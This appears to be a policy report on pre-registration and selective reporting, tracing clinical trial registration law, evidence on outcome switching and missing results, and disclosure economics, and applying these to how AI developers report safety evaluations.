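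The journal editors' rule gave companies a reason to register even trials that might fail. A company had to decide whether to register before it knew the result, and if it did not register, it could not publish a success in a major journal. The editors could not punish a company that did not want to publish. They also did not require anyone to post results, so a registered trial could still go unpublished. A similar rule would influence AI developers less, because they do not depend on journals.

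### Vioxx

At the end of September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) after a trial found that long-term use nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The withdrawal came too late to influence the editors' announcement, but it added to the pressure for a law. In *Principles for Strengthening the Integrity of Clinical Research*, Korn and Ehringhaus (2006) name Vioxx and the antidepressant studies as cases that had shaken public confidence in medical research.

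The dispute over selective reporting concerned an earlier trial, VIGOR, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2000. It compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to see whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. The article reported rates of 0.4% with Vioxx and 0.1% with naproxen, and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart.

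In December 2005 the journal's editors issued an expression of concern. The article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Including them brought the count to 20, compared with four in the naproxen group. All three were in patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin to protect their hearts, although the article had suggested that the extra risk was concentrated among patients who did. According to the editors, at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication.

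The authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after the preset cutoff date for counting cardiovascular events. The editors objected that the researchers had kept counting stomach problems for another month, and that nobody had told the journal about the two dates.

Registering the trial's existence would not have helped, since everyone knew about VIGOR. A public analysis plan would have revealed the two cutoff dates, and a reviewer could have asked why the earlier one applied to heart attacks. But if the authors had set the dates beforehand, as they said, they followed their plan and still published an incomplete account of the drug's risks. Readers needed the full list of harmful events as well as the plan.

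### The 2007 law

By 2005 Congress was considering the Fair Access to Clinical Trials Act, and the WHO was building a platform to link registries worldwide. *Registering transparency*, a history of that platform, notes that advocates of registration had spent two decades describing the problem as bias. After paroxetine and Vioxx, politicians could describe it as a matter of patient safety.

A third case involved rosiglitazone, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug. In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a combined analysis of 42 trials, which found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher in patients who took the drug. Some of the trials came from the register that the company had set up around the time of its settlement with New York. Later evidence was more reassuring, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. But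 the case showed that outsiders could use posted results to find a possible danger that was not clear from individual articles.

Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act that September. Section 801 legally required registration of "applicable clinical trials". These are mostly controlled trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates, excluding phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. The company or institution responsible for a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. This deadline is slightly looser than the editors' rule, which requires registration before enrollment, but the law applies whether or not anyone plans to publish.

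The larger change was a duty to report results, normally within one year of collecting the last data for the primary outcome. The responsible party had to post how many patients entered and left the trial, their basic characteristics, and the results for every primary and secondary outcome, with statistical tests. From 2009, it also had to report serious adverse events and the more common minor ones. A company could delay posting if it was still seeking approval for a new product or a new use.

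The law required trial results only for products that the FDA had approved, so a company that abandoned a drug after a bad trial might never have to publish the data. Congress told the health department to decide by 2010 whether to extend the requirement to unapproved products.

The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for violations, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues more than 30 days after the government gives notice. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts. Federal agencies can also withhold grant money, and the registry can publicly mark a trial as noncompliant. If the government enforced the law, a late report could therefore cost a large company far more than preparing it.

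### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The best-known measurement of selective reporting appeared in January 2008, four months after the law, so it did not prompt Congress to act. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

Turner and colleagues could check which trials had been published because the FDA had long kept what amounted to a private registry. A company that wants to sell a drug must tell the agency about every trial it intends to use to support its application, specify the methods beforehand, and later submit the results and raw data. The researchers obtained the agency's reviews for drugs it had approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a published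 article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive and 24 negative. It considered the other 12 questionable, mostly because they had failed on their primary outcome but succeeded on several others. These verdicts heavily influenced what happened to the trials afterwards.

| FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published | Total |
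|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94%) presented their trials as positive, whereas the FDA's figure was 51%. In the 11 articles that contradicted the agency, the drug had not significantly outperformed the placebo on the planned primary outcome, and the articles highlighted some other, positive result. Nine of them omitted the failed primary result and two gave it less prominence.

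Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journal articles exaggerated the drugs' benefits. They used effect size, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the complete FDA data, so the published figure was about a third too high. Across the 12 drugs, benefits were exaggerated by 11% to 69%.

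Their figures also show roughly where the inflation came from. The FDA's data for only the published trials give an effect of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for the other 0.04. A register of trials alone would address only the larger part, and only if outsiders could get the missing results.

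The study is limited to one class of drugs and to whether they worked, not whether they were safe. It excluded articles that pooled several trials, so it probably counted some published trials as unpublished. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They also stressed that each drug did better than a placebo when all its trials were combined, which means the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

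The FDA's private file kept companies from hiding failed trials from the agency when they applied for approval. It did little for doctors, though, while the agency's reviews were hard to get. For eight of the older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. No regulator has such a file for AI safety tests, so nobody can yet repeat this comparison for model reports.

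### The 2016 Final Rule

The health department issued its regulation, known as the Final Rule, in September 2016, six years after the 2010 deadline. The rule took effect in January 2017 and closed the largest gap in the law by requiring results from trials of products that the FDA has not approved, including abandoned ones. A company that certifies it is still developing such a product can delay its results for up to two more years.

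The Final Rule also requires the responsible party to report deaths from any cause in each group, and to post the full protocol and statistical analysis plan with the results. The responsible party may black out trade secrets and personal information in these documents. Readers can then check whether researchers analyzed the data as planned, but they usually see the detailed plan only after the trial is over and must rely on the registered outcomes until then. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see whether a company changed its registered primary outcome during the trial.

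On the same day, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would require every clinical trial it funded to be registered and to report its results, including phase 1 trials and behavioral studies. The penalties in the 2007 law stayed in place, but many sponsors missed their deadlines, and the FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

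## Did registration stop selective reporting in medicine and social science?

Registration probably reduced selective reporting in medicine, but it did not stop it. Researchers now register most clinical trials, yet in several samples between a quarter and a third of published articles gave a different primary outcome from the one registered. Almost 30% of the US trials that probably have to post their results have not posted them. In economics and psychology, registration alone seems to have changed published results very little. Selective reporting seems less common in studies that had a detailed analysis plan or a plan that reviewers approved in advance. Most of this evidence compares newer studies with older ones, or researchers who chose to register with those who did not, so the cause of any difference is uncertain.

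### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Research on heart disease provides some striking evidence for registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only two (8%) did. Researchers registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

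Kaplan and Irvin think registration helps explain the fall. A researcher who has publicly named a primary outcome cannot easily promote a different one after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

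They also considered other explanations. Beating an effective drug is harder than beating a placebo, but about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo. Industry was involved in 23 of the 25 later trials, which would be expected to make results look better. Unpublished failures could not explain the fall either, because leaving them out makes the published results look too good. An earlier analysis had also found that researchers published 97% of trials this large.

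The main weakness is that all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. For example, approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer good drugs to test. Many of the later trials were also registered late. According to Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of those 18 were probably under way before anyone could register them.

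The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as weight, blood pressure or the condition of the arteries, which are usually easier to improve than survival. Of the 25 later trials, 21 counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and blood clots. This change cannot fully explain the drop in successes, because about half of the early trials that counted such events found a benefit, compared with one of the later 21.

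Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials across medicine, of which 33 (27.5%) significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. That rate is low, but still much higher than Kaplan and Irvin's 8%. Registration may well have contributed to the fall in positive results that Kaplan and Irvin found, but their comparison cannot show how much.

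### Outcome switching

Comparing each published article with its registry entry tests registration more directly. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2009) did this for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. All appeared in leading journals in 2008, three years after the journal editors' rule took effect.

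Fewer than half of the trials (147) had an adequate entry, meaning that the researchers had registered before the trial ended and clearly named a primary outcome. Another 89 had no registration, and most of the rest had a late or vague one. Among the 147 adequate entries, 46 (31%) differed from the published article. Mathieu and colleagues could assess how the difference affected the results in only 23 of these cases, and in 19 of the 23 it favored a statistically significant finding.

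Registration became much more common over the next decade, but outcome switching did not become much rarer. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) examined 559 published trials. Only four were unregistered, but 92 were registered only after the study was complete, and 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry. Of the 389 trials with a clear primary outcome registered in advance, 130 (33%) changed at least one primary outcome. The most common change was to omit a registered primary outcome or stop calling it primary.

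Other samples give similar figures. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, the published primary outcome differed from the one first registered in 26% of 413 trials. In another 13%, the registered outcome was too vague to compare with the published one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27%) on digestive and liver diseases. The most common was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome, which the journal editors had tried to prevent in 2005.

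These studies cover different fields and use different definitions, so they can't establish a precise trend. Not every change is suspicious, but researchers rarely explain their reasons. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) examined 466 articles and found that 124 reported primary outcomes entirely different from those registered. Only four articles gave specific reasons for a discrepancy.

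Researchers can also change the registry entry itself. According to *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials*, they had changed the primary outcome in 28,229 of 89,204 registered studies (32%). The odds of a change after the last primary-outcome measurement were 84% higher for studies with industry funding. Some of these edits may only have clarified the wording. Readers have to check older versions of the entry to find the changes, because the current version may match the article.

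### How journals responded to corrections

In late 2015 a team at the University of Oxford tried to correct outcome switching as it happened. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared each article with the trial's original protocol or, if that was not public, its registry entry, and wrote to the journal about every undisclosed discrepancy. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes as long as they say so and explain why.

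Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. That figure overstates the problem, because a single missing or added secondary outcome was enough to trigger one. Primary outcomes were reported more reliably, with 76% reported correctly, but 13 trials omitted at least one. The articles also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, and each was another chance to find a significant result.

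The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* printed 80% of those it received, after an average wait of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* received only seven letters between them and published them all online. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 31 they received.

Some of the editors' objections were reasonable. Those at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes learn that their original outcomes were poor. But CONSORT allows researchers to improve their outcomes, so this does not justify hiding the change. The *Annals* editors also reviewed the disputed articles and found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials. Goldacre and colleagues did not try to show that the discrepancies had changed any trial's conclusion.

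Other objections were weaker. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although the trials in the sample had added an average of more than five unplanned outcomes each. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol and registry entry. This comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began.

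The team put all its coding online for researchers and editors to challenge, and learned of two errors among 756 reported discrepancies. The team also added two outcomes to its own study after it began, and disclosed this in the article.

Six weeks in five journals is a small sample, and editors may have become stricter since 2015. Still, these were among the journals that had imposed the registration rule ten years earlier. They could check most articles against a public plan, but often did not make authors explain the differences.

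### Missing results and the US reporting law

The first deadlines for posting results under the 2007 law's Final Rule arrived in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used registry data to identify 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019.

Researchers and companies had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (41%) and late for another 964, while the remaining 1,523 had no results on the registry. The share submitted on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues excluded trials that had official permission to delay or whose legal status was unclear. They did not check whether results had appeared elsewhere, such as in a journal.

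After adjustment for other differences between trials, drug and device companies had about three times the odds of universities and hospitals of reporting on time. The organizations with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of the smallest ones. US government bodies did worst, reporting 31% of their trials on time. If concealment were the main cause of missed deadlines, companies with products to sell should have done worse than universities, so lack of staff or attention probably explains many of them. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it at all, and some of those delays may have been deliberate.

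*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, 46% had summary results in a registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. The law did not necessarily cover all of these trials. Where researchers report results matters because a doctor could eventually find most of these results, but only by searching journals and conference abstracts.

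When results are missing, the FDA can send a pre-notice asking the responsible company or researcher to check the record and correct any problem. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine.

| Action | Effect | Use up to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Asks for voluntary compliance before any formal step | Sent to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on March 30, 2026 |
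| Pre-notice | Identifies a possible violation and asks for correction | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | States that the FDA has found a violation | 8 since 2021 |
| Fine | Penalizes a continuing violation | None listed |

The counts of notices come from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a commentary on FDA law. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed the same eight formal notices and showed no fine for any of them. The Center Square reported in April that no notice or pre-notice had yet led to a civil penalty. By comparison, DeVito and colleagues counted 2,487 trials in breach of the law in September 2019 alone.

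The FDA has chosen not to use fines. According to its 2024 reply to a petition, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had asked it to send at least 250 pre-notices (warnings) a year, follow them up more strictly and fine those who still refused to comply. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to impose penalties, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Anyone can now see which companies have been warned, which may embarrass some into reporting.

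The FDA (2026) disclosed in April that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the registry. This is lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, though the two figures may cover different trials. King &amp; Spalding, a law firm, noted that the FDA had not disclosed which period it examined. Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold replied that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who was responsible. Both explanations could be true, and the number of missing results does not show how many were unfavorable.

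The FDA continued enforcement in October, when it wrote to Duchesnay and Addex about missing trial data (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). An FDA pre-notice to Duchesnay concerned a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. Warnings like these may get the results of individual trials posted, but a company deciding whether to post an embarrassing result has had little reason to expect a fine.

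### Newer antidepressants

In a 2008 study, Turner and colleagues compared FDA files with journal articles and showed how journals exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants. They later repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing results clearly reported, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six of the remaining eight were not published, including five trials of a single drug, vilazodone.

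The last two trials, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in an article that pooled their data. Neither had succeeded on its own. The article did not use the planned method for handling patients who had dropped out, and the change made the combined result significant. Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would not have done so. The article put the combined result in its summary but did not report the individual failures until the fifth page of the results.

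The journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefits less. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap of 0.05 compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. When the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap almost disappeared, though this excluded many of the less successful doses. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, the team found no selective publication.

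This is encouraging, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. The new trials began under different rules, but they were also about three times as large, and companies may find a large trial harder to ignore. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and the publicity around antidepressants could also have changed companies' behavior, though they think the new registration and reporting policies probably played a major role. With only four drugs, a change of policy at one or two companies could have produced much of the difference.

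### Economics and psychology

Social scientists usually register voluntarily, so researchers can compare registered and unregistered studies from the same years. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials published in 15 leading economics journals. It looks for signs of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If researchers p-hack, or journals prefer significant results, too many of these statistics will fall just past the conventional threshold for significance.

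Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking in trials from 2018 to 2021, but that trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of it. Registration alone probably made little difference because many registrations had no such plan, or one too vague to limit what the researchers did with the data. An economist who registers only a topic and a main outcome can still choose which participants to exclude and which variables to adjust for.

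Economists choose whether to write a complete plan, which complicates this comparison. Those who do may already be more careful, or may work on large projects whose funders insist on rigor. The sample also contained only published articles, so it could not show how many registered trials were never published. Even so, the comparison is more informative than one between registered and unregistered studies alone, because everyone in the group with complete plans had also registered. The better results were associated with something about the plans or the people who write them.

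*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) found a similar pattern in psychology. It compared 193 studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registration with 193 related studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies reported positive results just as often, and their effects were no smaller. Their samples were larger, which is an improvement, but there was no clear sign that registration had restrained the analysis.

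Many psychologists do not follow the plans they register. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies that *Psychological Science* published with a pre-registration badge between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. The deviations were mainly in sample sizes, rules for excluding data and statistical analyses. These were some of the first pre-registered studies in psychology, so inexperience may explain some of the deviations. But the badge showed only that a plan existed, and many readers would have assumed that the researchers had followed it.

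In psychology, registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the study begins, have supported their hypotheses much less often than ordinary articles. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The data supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

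Part of this difference comes from the kind of research involved. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which few of the ordinary articles did. Psychologists may also use the format for hypotheses they doubt, since the journal will publish a negative result. Among the registered reports that tested something new, half supported the hypothesis, which is still far below 96%.

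The ordinary articles would look suspicious even without a comparison. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, they would need studies with a 96% chance of detecting a real effect to get positive results 96% of the time. Researchers usually aim for about 80% and often fall short. Some results must therefore have been selected, either in the analysis or in deciding what to publish. The comparison with registered reports gives a rough idea of what psychologists find without that selection, but it can't separate the effect of the format from differences in the hypotheses they chose to test.

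### A retracted paper on rigorous research

In 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They described 16 new findings from four laboratories and the laboratories' attempts to repeat them. They reported a success rate of 86% and credited practices that included large samples and pre-registration. The result seemed to show how well such practices could work. The authors included Nosek and other prominent advocates of these methods.

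The journal retracted the article in September 2024. The laboratories had registered their individual experiments but not the analysis behind the main claim, although the article said they had. The editors were also concerned that the researchers had chosen measures and analyses after seeing the data. The project had set out to study a different question, why some findings seem to weaken when studies are repeated. The researchers admitted that their statement about pre-registration was wrong but disputed other criticisms.

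The retraction shows how easily a true statement about one part of a project can turn into a false one about the whole. It does not show that the 16 findings were false or that pre-registration is useless. The journal's reviewers missed the problem. Two outside researchers, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, raised it after publication, and the project's public records let others check the original plans.

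### Which feature did the work?

None of these studies assigned researchers at random to register their work, so the separate effects of registration, detailed plans, prior review, results reporting and enforcement are hard to measure. For example, *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* reports that 34% of articles in journals that required registration had a different primary outcome from the registered one, compared with 58% in other journals. The requirement may have made authors more careful, or careful authors may have preferred journals that required registration.

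Registering that a trial exists probably makes it harder to leave its results unpublished. In Turner's list of newer antidepressant trials, 15 had disappointing results. All eight with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the seven without one were never published. This is weak evidence, because five of those six trials concerned one drug and the unregistered trials may have been older. Registration also did not ensure honest reporting, since the eight registered trials included the two desvenlafaxine trials that the company pooled and reanalyzed.

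A detailed analysis plan is a better defense against that kind of change, and the economics results suggest that it works to some extent. But someone still has to compare the plan with the article, and medical journals often failed to do so even when Goldacre's team had already made the comparison for them.

Prior review is associated with the largest difference in results, but registered reports also include a promise to publish and a final check against the plan. Scheel and colleagues could not tell which of these safeguards mattered most. The promise to publish probably matters a great deal for psychologists, who otherwise have little reason to write up a failed experiment.

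The duty to report has made thousands of results public, though many arrived late. The US record provides no evidence on whether fines would bring in the missing results, because the FDA has not listed any fines.

The FDA's private files contain the most complete record of antidepressant trials. Companies needed the agency's approval to sell the drugs, so they couldn't hide failed trials from it as easily as they could from doctors.

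## Why would advance commitment change what a developer discloses?

Committing in advance can change what a developer discloses because readers then know which results should exist. If a registered result is missing from the model report, readers can treat the gap as bad news, and a developer that expects this has less to gain from omitting it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s, mostly between sellers and buyers. Their models generally support registration, but they also identify conditions under which it fails, and some predict that a duty to disclose will lead companies to run fewer tests.

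### Publishing the lowest of ten runs

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone build a weapon. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the developer has said it will treat a model scoring 50 or more as dangerous. This model's true score, its average over endless repetitions of the test, is 52. Any single run differs from 52 by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 3.

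Suppose a model's true score is 52 on a test where scores of 50 or above indicate danger, and each run has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. A single run will score below 50 about 25% of the time. If the developer runs the test ten times, independently, and publishes only the lowest score, the published result will indicate danger only if all ten runs come out at 50 or above. The chance of that is 0.7475¹⁰, or about 5%, so the developer will have a reassuring score to publish about 95% of the time. On average, the lowest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, which is 52 − 1.54 × 3, or about 47.4.

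| Number of runs | Chance that the lowest score is below 50 | Average lowest score | Chance that the average of all runs is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 52.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 49.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 77% | 48.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 95% | 47.4 | 2% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 46.4 | 0.1% |

Extra runs make a complete report more accurate and a selective one more misleading. Both effects are smaller if the runs share some of their error, for instance because they all use the same questions. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the lowest score in ten runs is about 48.7 on average.

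A reader who knew that the developer had published the lowest of ten scores could correct for it by adding 4.6 points. Selective reporting misleads readers when they don't know how many runs there were. Ottaviani (2024), in *Some Economics of Clinical Trials*, quotes the French mathematician Cournot, who in 1843 described a person who hears an experimenter's result but not how many attempts the experimenter made. Users of Chatbot Arena were in much the same position before *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted the private variants that Meta had tested.

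### Why silence can count as bad news

A developer does not have to publish everything, but readers can draw conclusions from what it leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrated this with a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the merchant knows how many. He may withhold the number, but he can't lie about it. If he says a box holds "at least six", buyers will conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they will assume the box is empty. The merchant therefore does best by telling them the exact number.

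Suppose that developers' danger scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that every developer knows its own score. If nobody published, readers would assume an average score of 50. Any developer with a score below 50 would then gain by publishing it. Once those developers had published, the silent ones would average 75, so everyone with a score below 75 would want to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing.

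Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion by considering a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He found that the salesman discloses everything relevant as long as the buyer acts sensibly on whatever the salesman reports. Milgrom set aside another outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman gives only useless ones, because it seemed unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information. This outcome is easier to imagine with model reports, because a developer loses little by staying silent if its customers never read the safety results.

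Both arguments make the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check what the seller tells them, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the results. The seller then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer can infer this only because he knows how many results there are. Milgrom suggested that a later model might make that number uncertain and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea.

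### When readers don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

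The danger scores show how much difference this makes. Suppose a fraction *p* of developers have no result, because they never ran the test, and that readers cannot tell which developers these are. Let *T* be the score that readers assume when a developer is silent. A developer with a score below *T* will publish it, and one with a score above *T* will not. The silent group therefore contains developers with no result, whose models average 50, and developers hiding scores between *T* and 100, whose models average (100 + *T*)/2. If readers' assumption is correct on average, *T* must equal the average of this mixed group:

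*T* = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*/100)(100 + *T*)/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*/100)]

The solution is *T* = 100/(1 + √*p*). If half of developers have no result, *T* is about 59, so a developer with a score of 95 can stay silent and readers will assume its model scored about 59. Even if only one developer in ten has no result, developers with scores above 76 will stay silent. Developers disclose every result only when *p* is zero, the case that Grossman and Milgrom studied.

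This hurts developers that have not run the test. Their models average 50, but readers treat them as 59s because some of the silent developers are hiding bad results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) describe firms with bad results as riding "on the coattails" of firms that don't know their own risks.

### What a registry adds

A registry removes the uncertainty about whether a result exists, but only for the tests that appear in it. If developers must register a test before running it, readers know that a result should exist, so *p* is zero and developers can no longer protect themselves by staying silent. If a developer registers ten runs and publishes one, readers also know how many runs to correct the score for.

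Even when a test is registered, its result may be missing for an innocent reason. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He reports good results and withholds bad ones, and when he says nothing, buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or the test was inconclusive. An AI developer could similarly withhold a bad result and let readers suppose that a software fault had spoiled the run.

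*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models selective reporting by drug companies whose trials can be positive, negative or inconclusive. In the model, a compulsory trial registry ends selective reporting when combined with a database of results, even if posting results is voluntary, but not by itself. The database lets a company prove that a trial was inconclusive, so doctors can assume that a registered trial with no posted results was negative.

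The policy Dahm and colleagues prefer depends on how suspicious doctors are. If doctors can work out which trials a company would have wanted to run, the paper favors a voluntary database with no registry. Doctors would expect the company to have run a trial and would read an empty database as a sign of failure, which would push the company to run the trial and post the result. If doctors cannot make such inferences, leaving companies alone produces more trials, while requiring both a registry and a database produces more complete information about fewer trials. Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to requiring both, because the extra information concerns drugs that society knows less about.

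Many missing trial results in medicine seem to have innocent causes, which suggests that readers would often be wrong to assume that a missing result hides a failure. Those innocent gaps make it easier for a company to hide a real failure. Enforcing reporting deadlines would also give readers better reason to be suspicious of any remaining gaps, because fewer of them would be innocent.

When readers are not suspicious enough to make a developer disclose, penalties can partly make up for it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds an investigator who sometimes catches a seller withholding information, and the seller must then pay damages to buyers. A company would compare the benefit of silence with the damages multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Under the US trial law, this expected penalty has been close to zero because the FDA has listed no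 fines.

### Kasy and Spiess's model of analysis plans

Readers can see from a list of tests what a report leaves out, but they also need to know what to conclude from an incomplete report. Kasy and Spiess (2024) address this in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* with a model in which an analyst examines data and reports some of it to a decision-maker, who acts on the report. The analyst wants a favorable decision whatever the data show. Their examples include a drug company seeking approval from a regulator and a researcher seeking publication from an editor. A developer seeking a regulator's permission to release an AI model would also fit this description.

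Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The decision-maker commits to a rule for turning plans and reports into decisions.
2. The analyst, who may know things about the subject that the decision-maker does not, sends a message before seeing the data. This message can be an analysis plan.
3. The analyst sees the results and chooses which of them to report.
4. The decision-maker applies the rule.

The analyst can hide results but cannot falsify them. Hiding works because the decision-maker doesn't know which results the analyst obtained, a condition Kasy and Spiess call "plausible deniability." An experiment may never have taken place, or the data may have been lost. If the decision-maker did know, they could demand every result and refuse approval if one were missing.

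In one example, an analyst wants to show that a treatment works and might obtain up to ten results, each with a probability between 50% and 90%. A naive reader treats the reported results as the full data and uses a test that should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time when there is none. Because the analyst chooses which results to report, the error rate is actually about 50%. A very cautious reader could insist on seeing all ten results, but all ten would exist only about 2% of the time, so this reader would almost never accept that a treatment worked.

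Without a plan, readers can do better by deciding for themselves which results to insist on, but they have to guess which ones the analyst will be able to obtain. In this example, the analyst knows beforehand which results will be available and lists them in a plan. Readers then accept the conclusion only if every listed result appears and the combined data pass the test. The error rate returns to 5%, and readers detect real effects considerably more often than they could without a plan.

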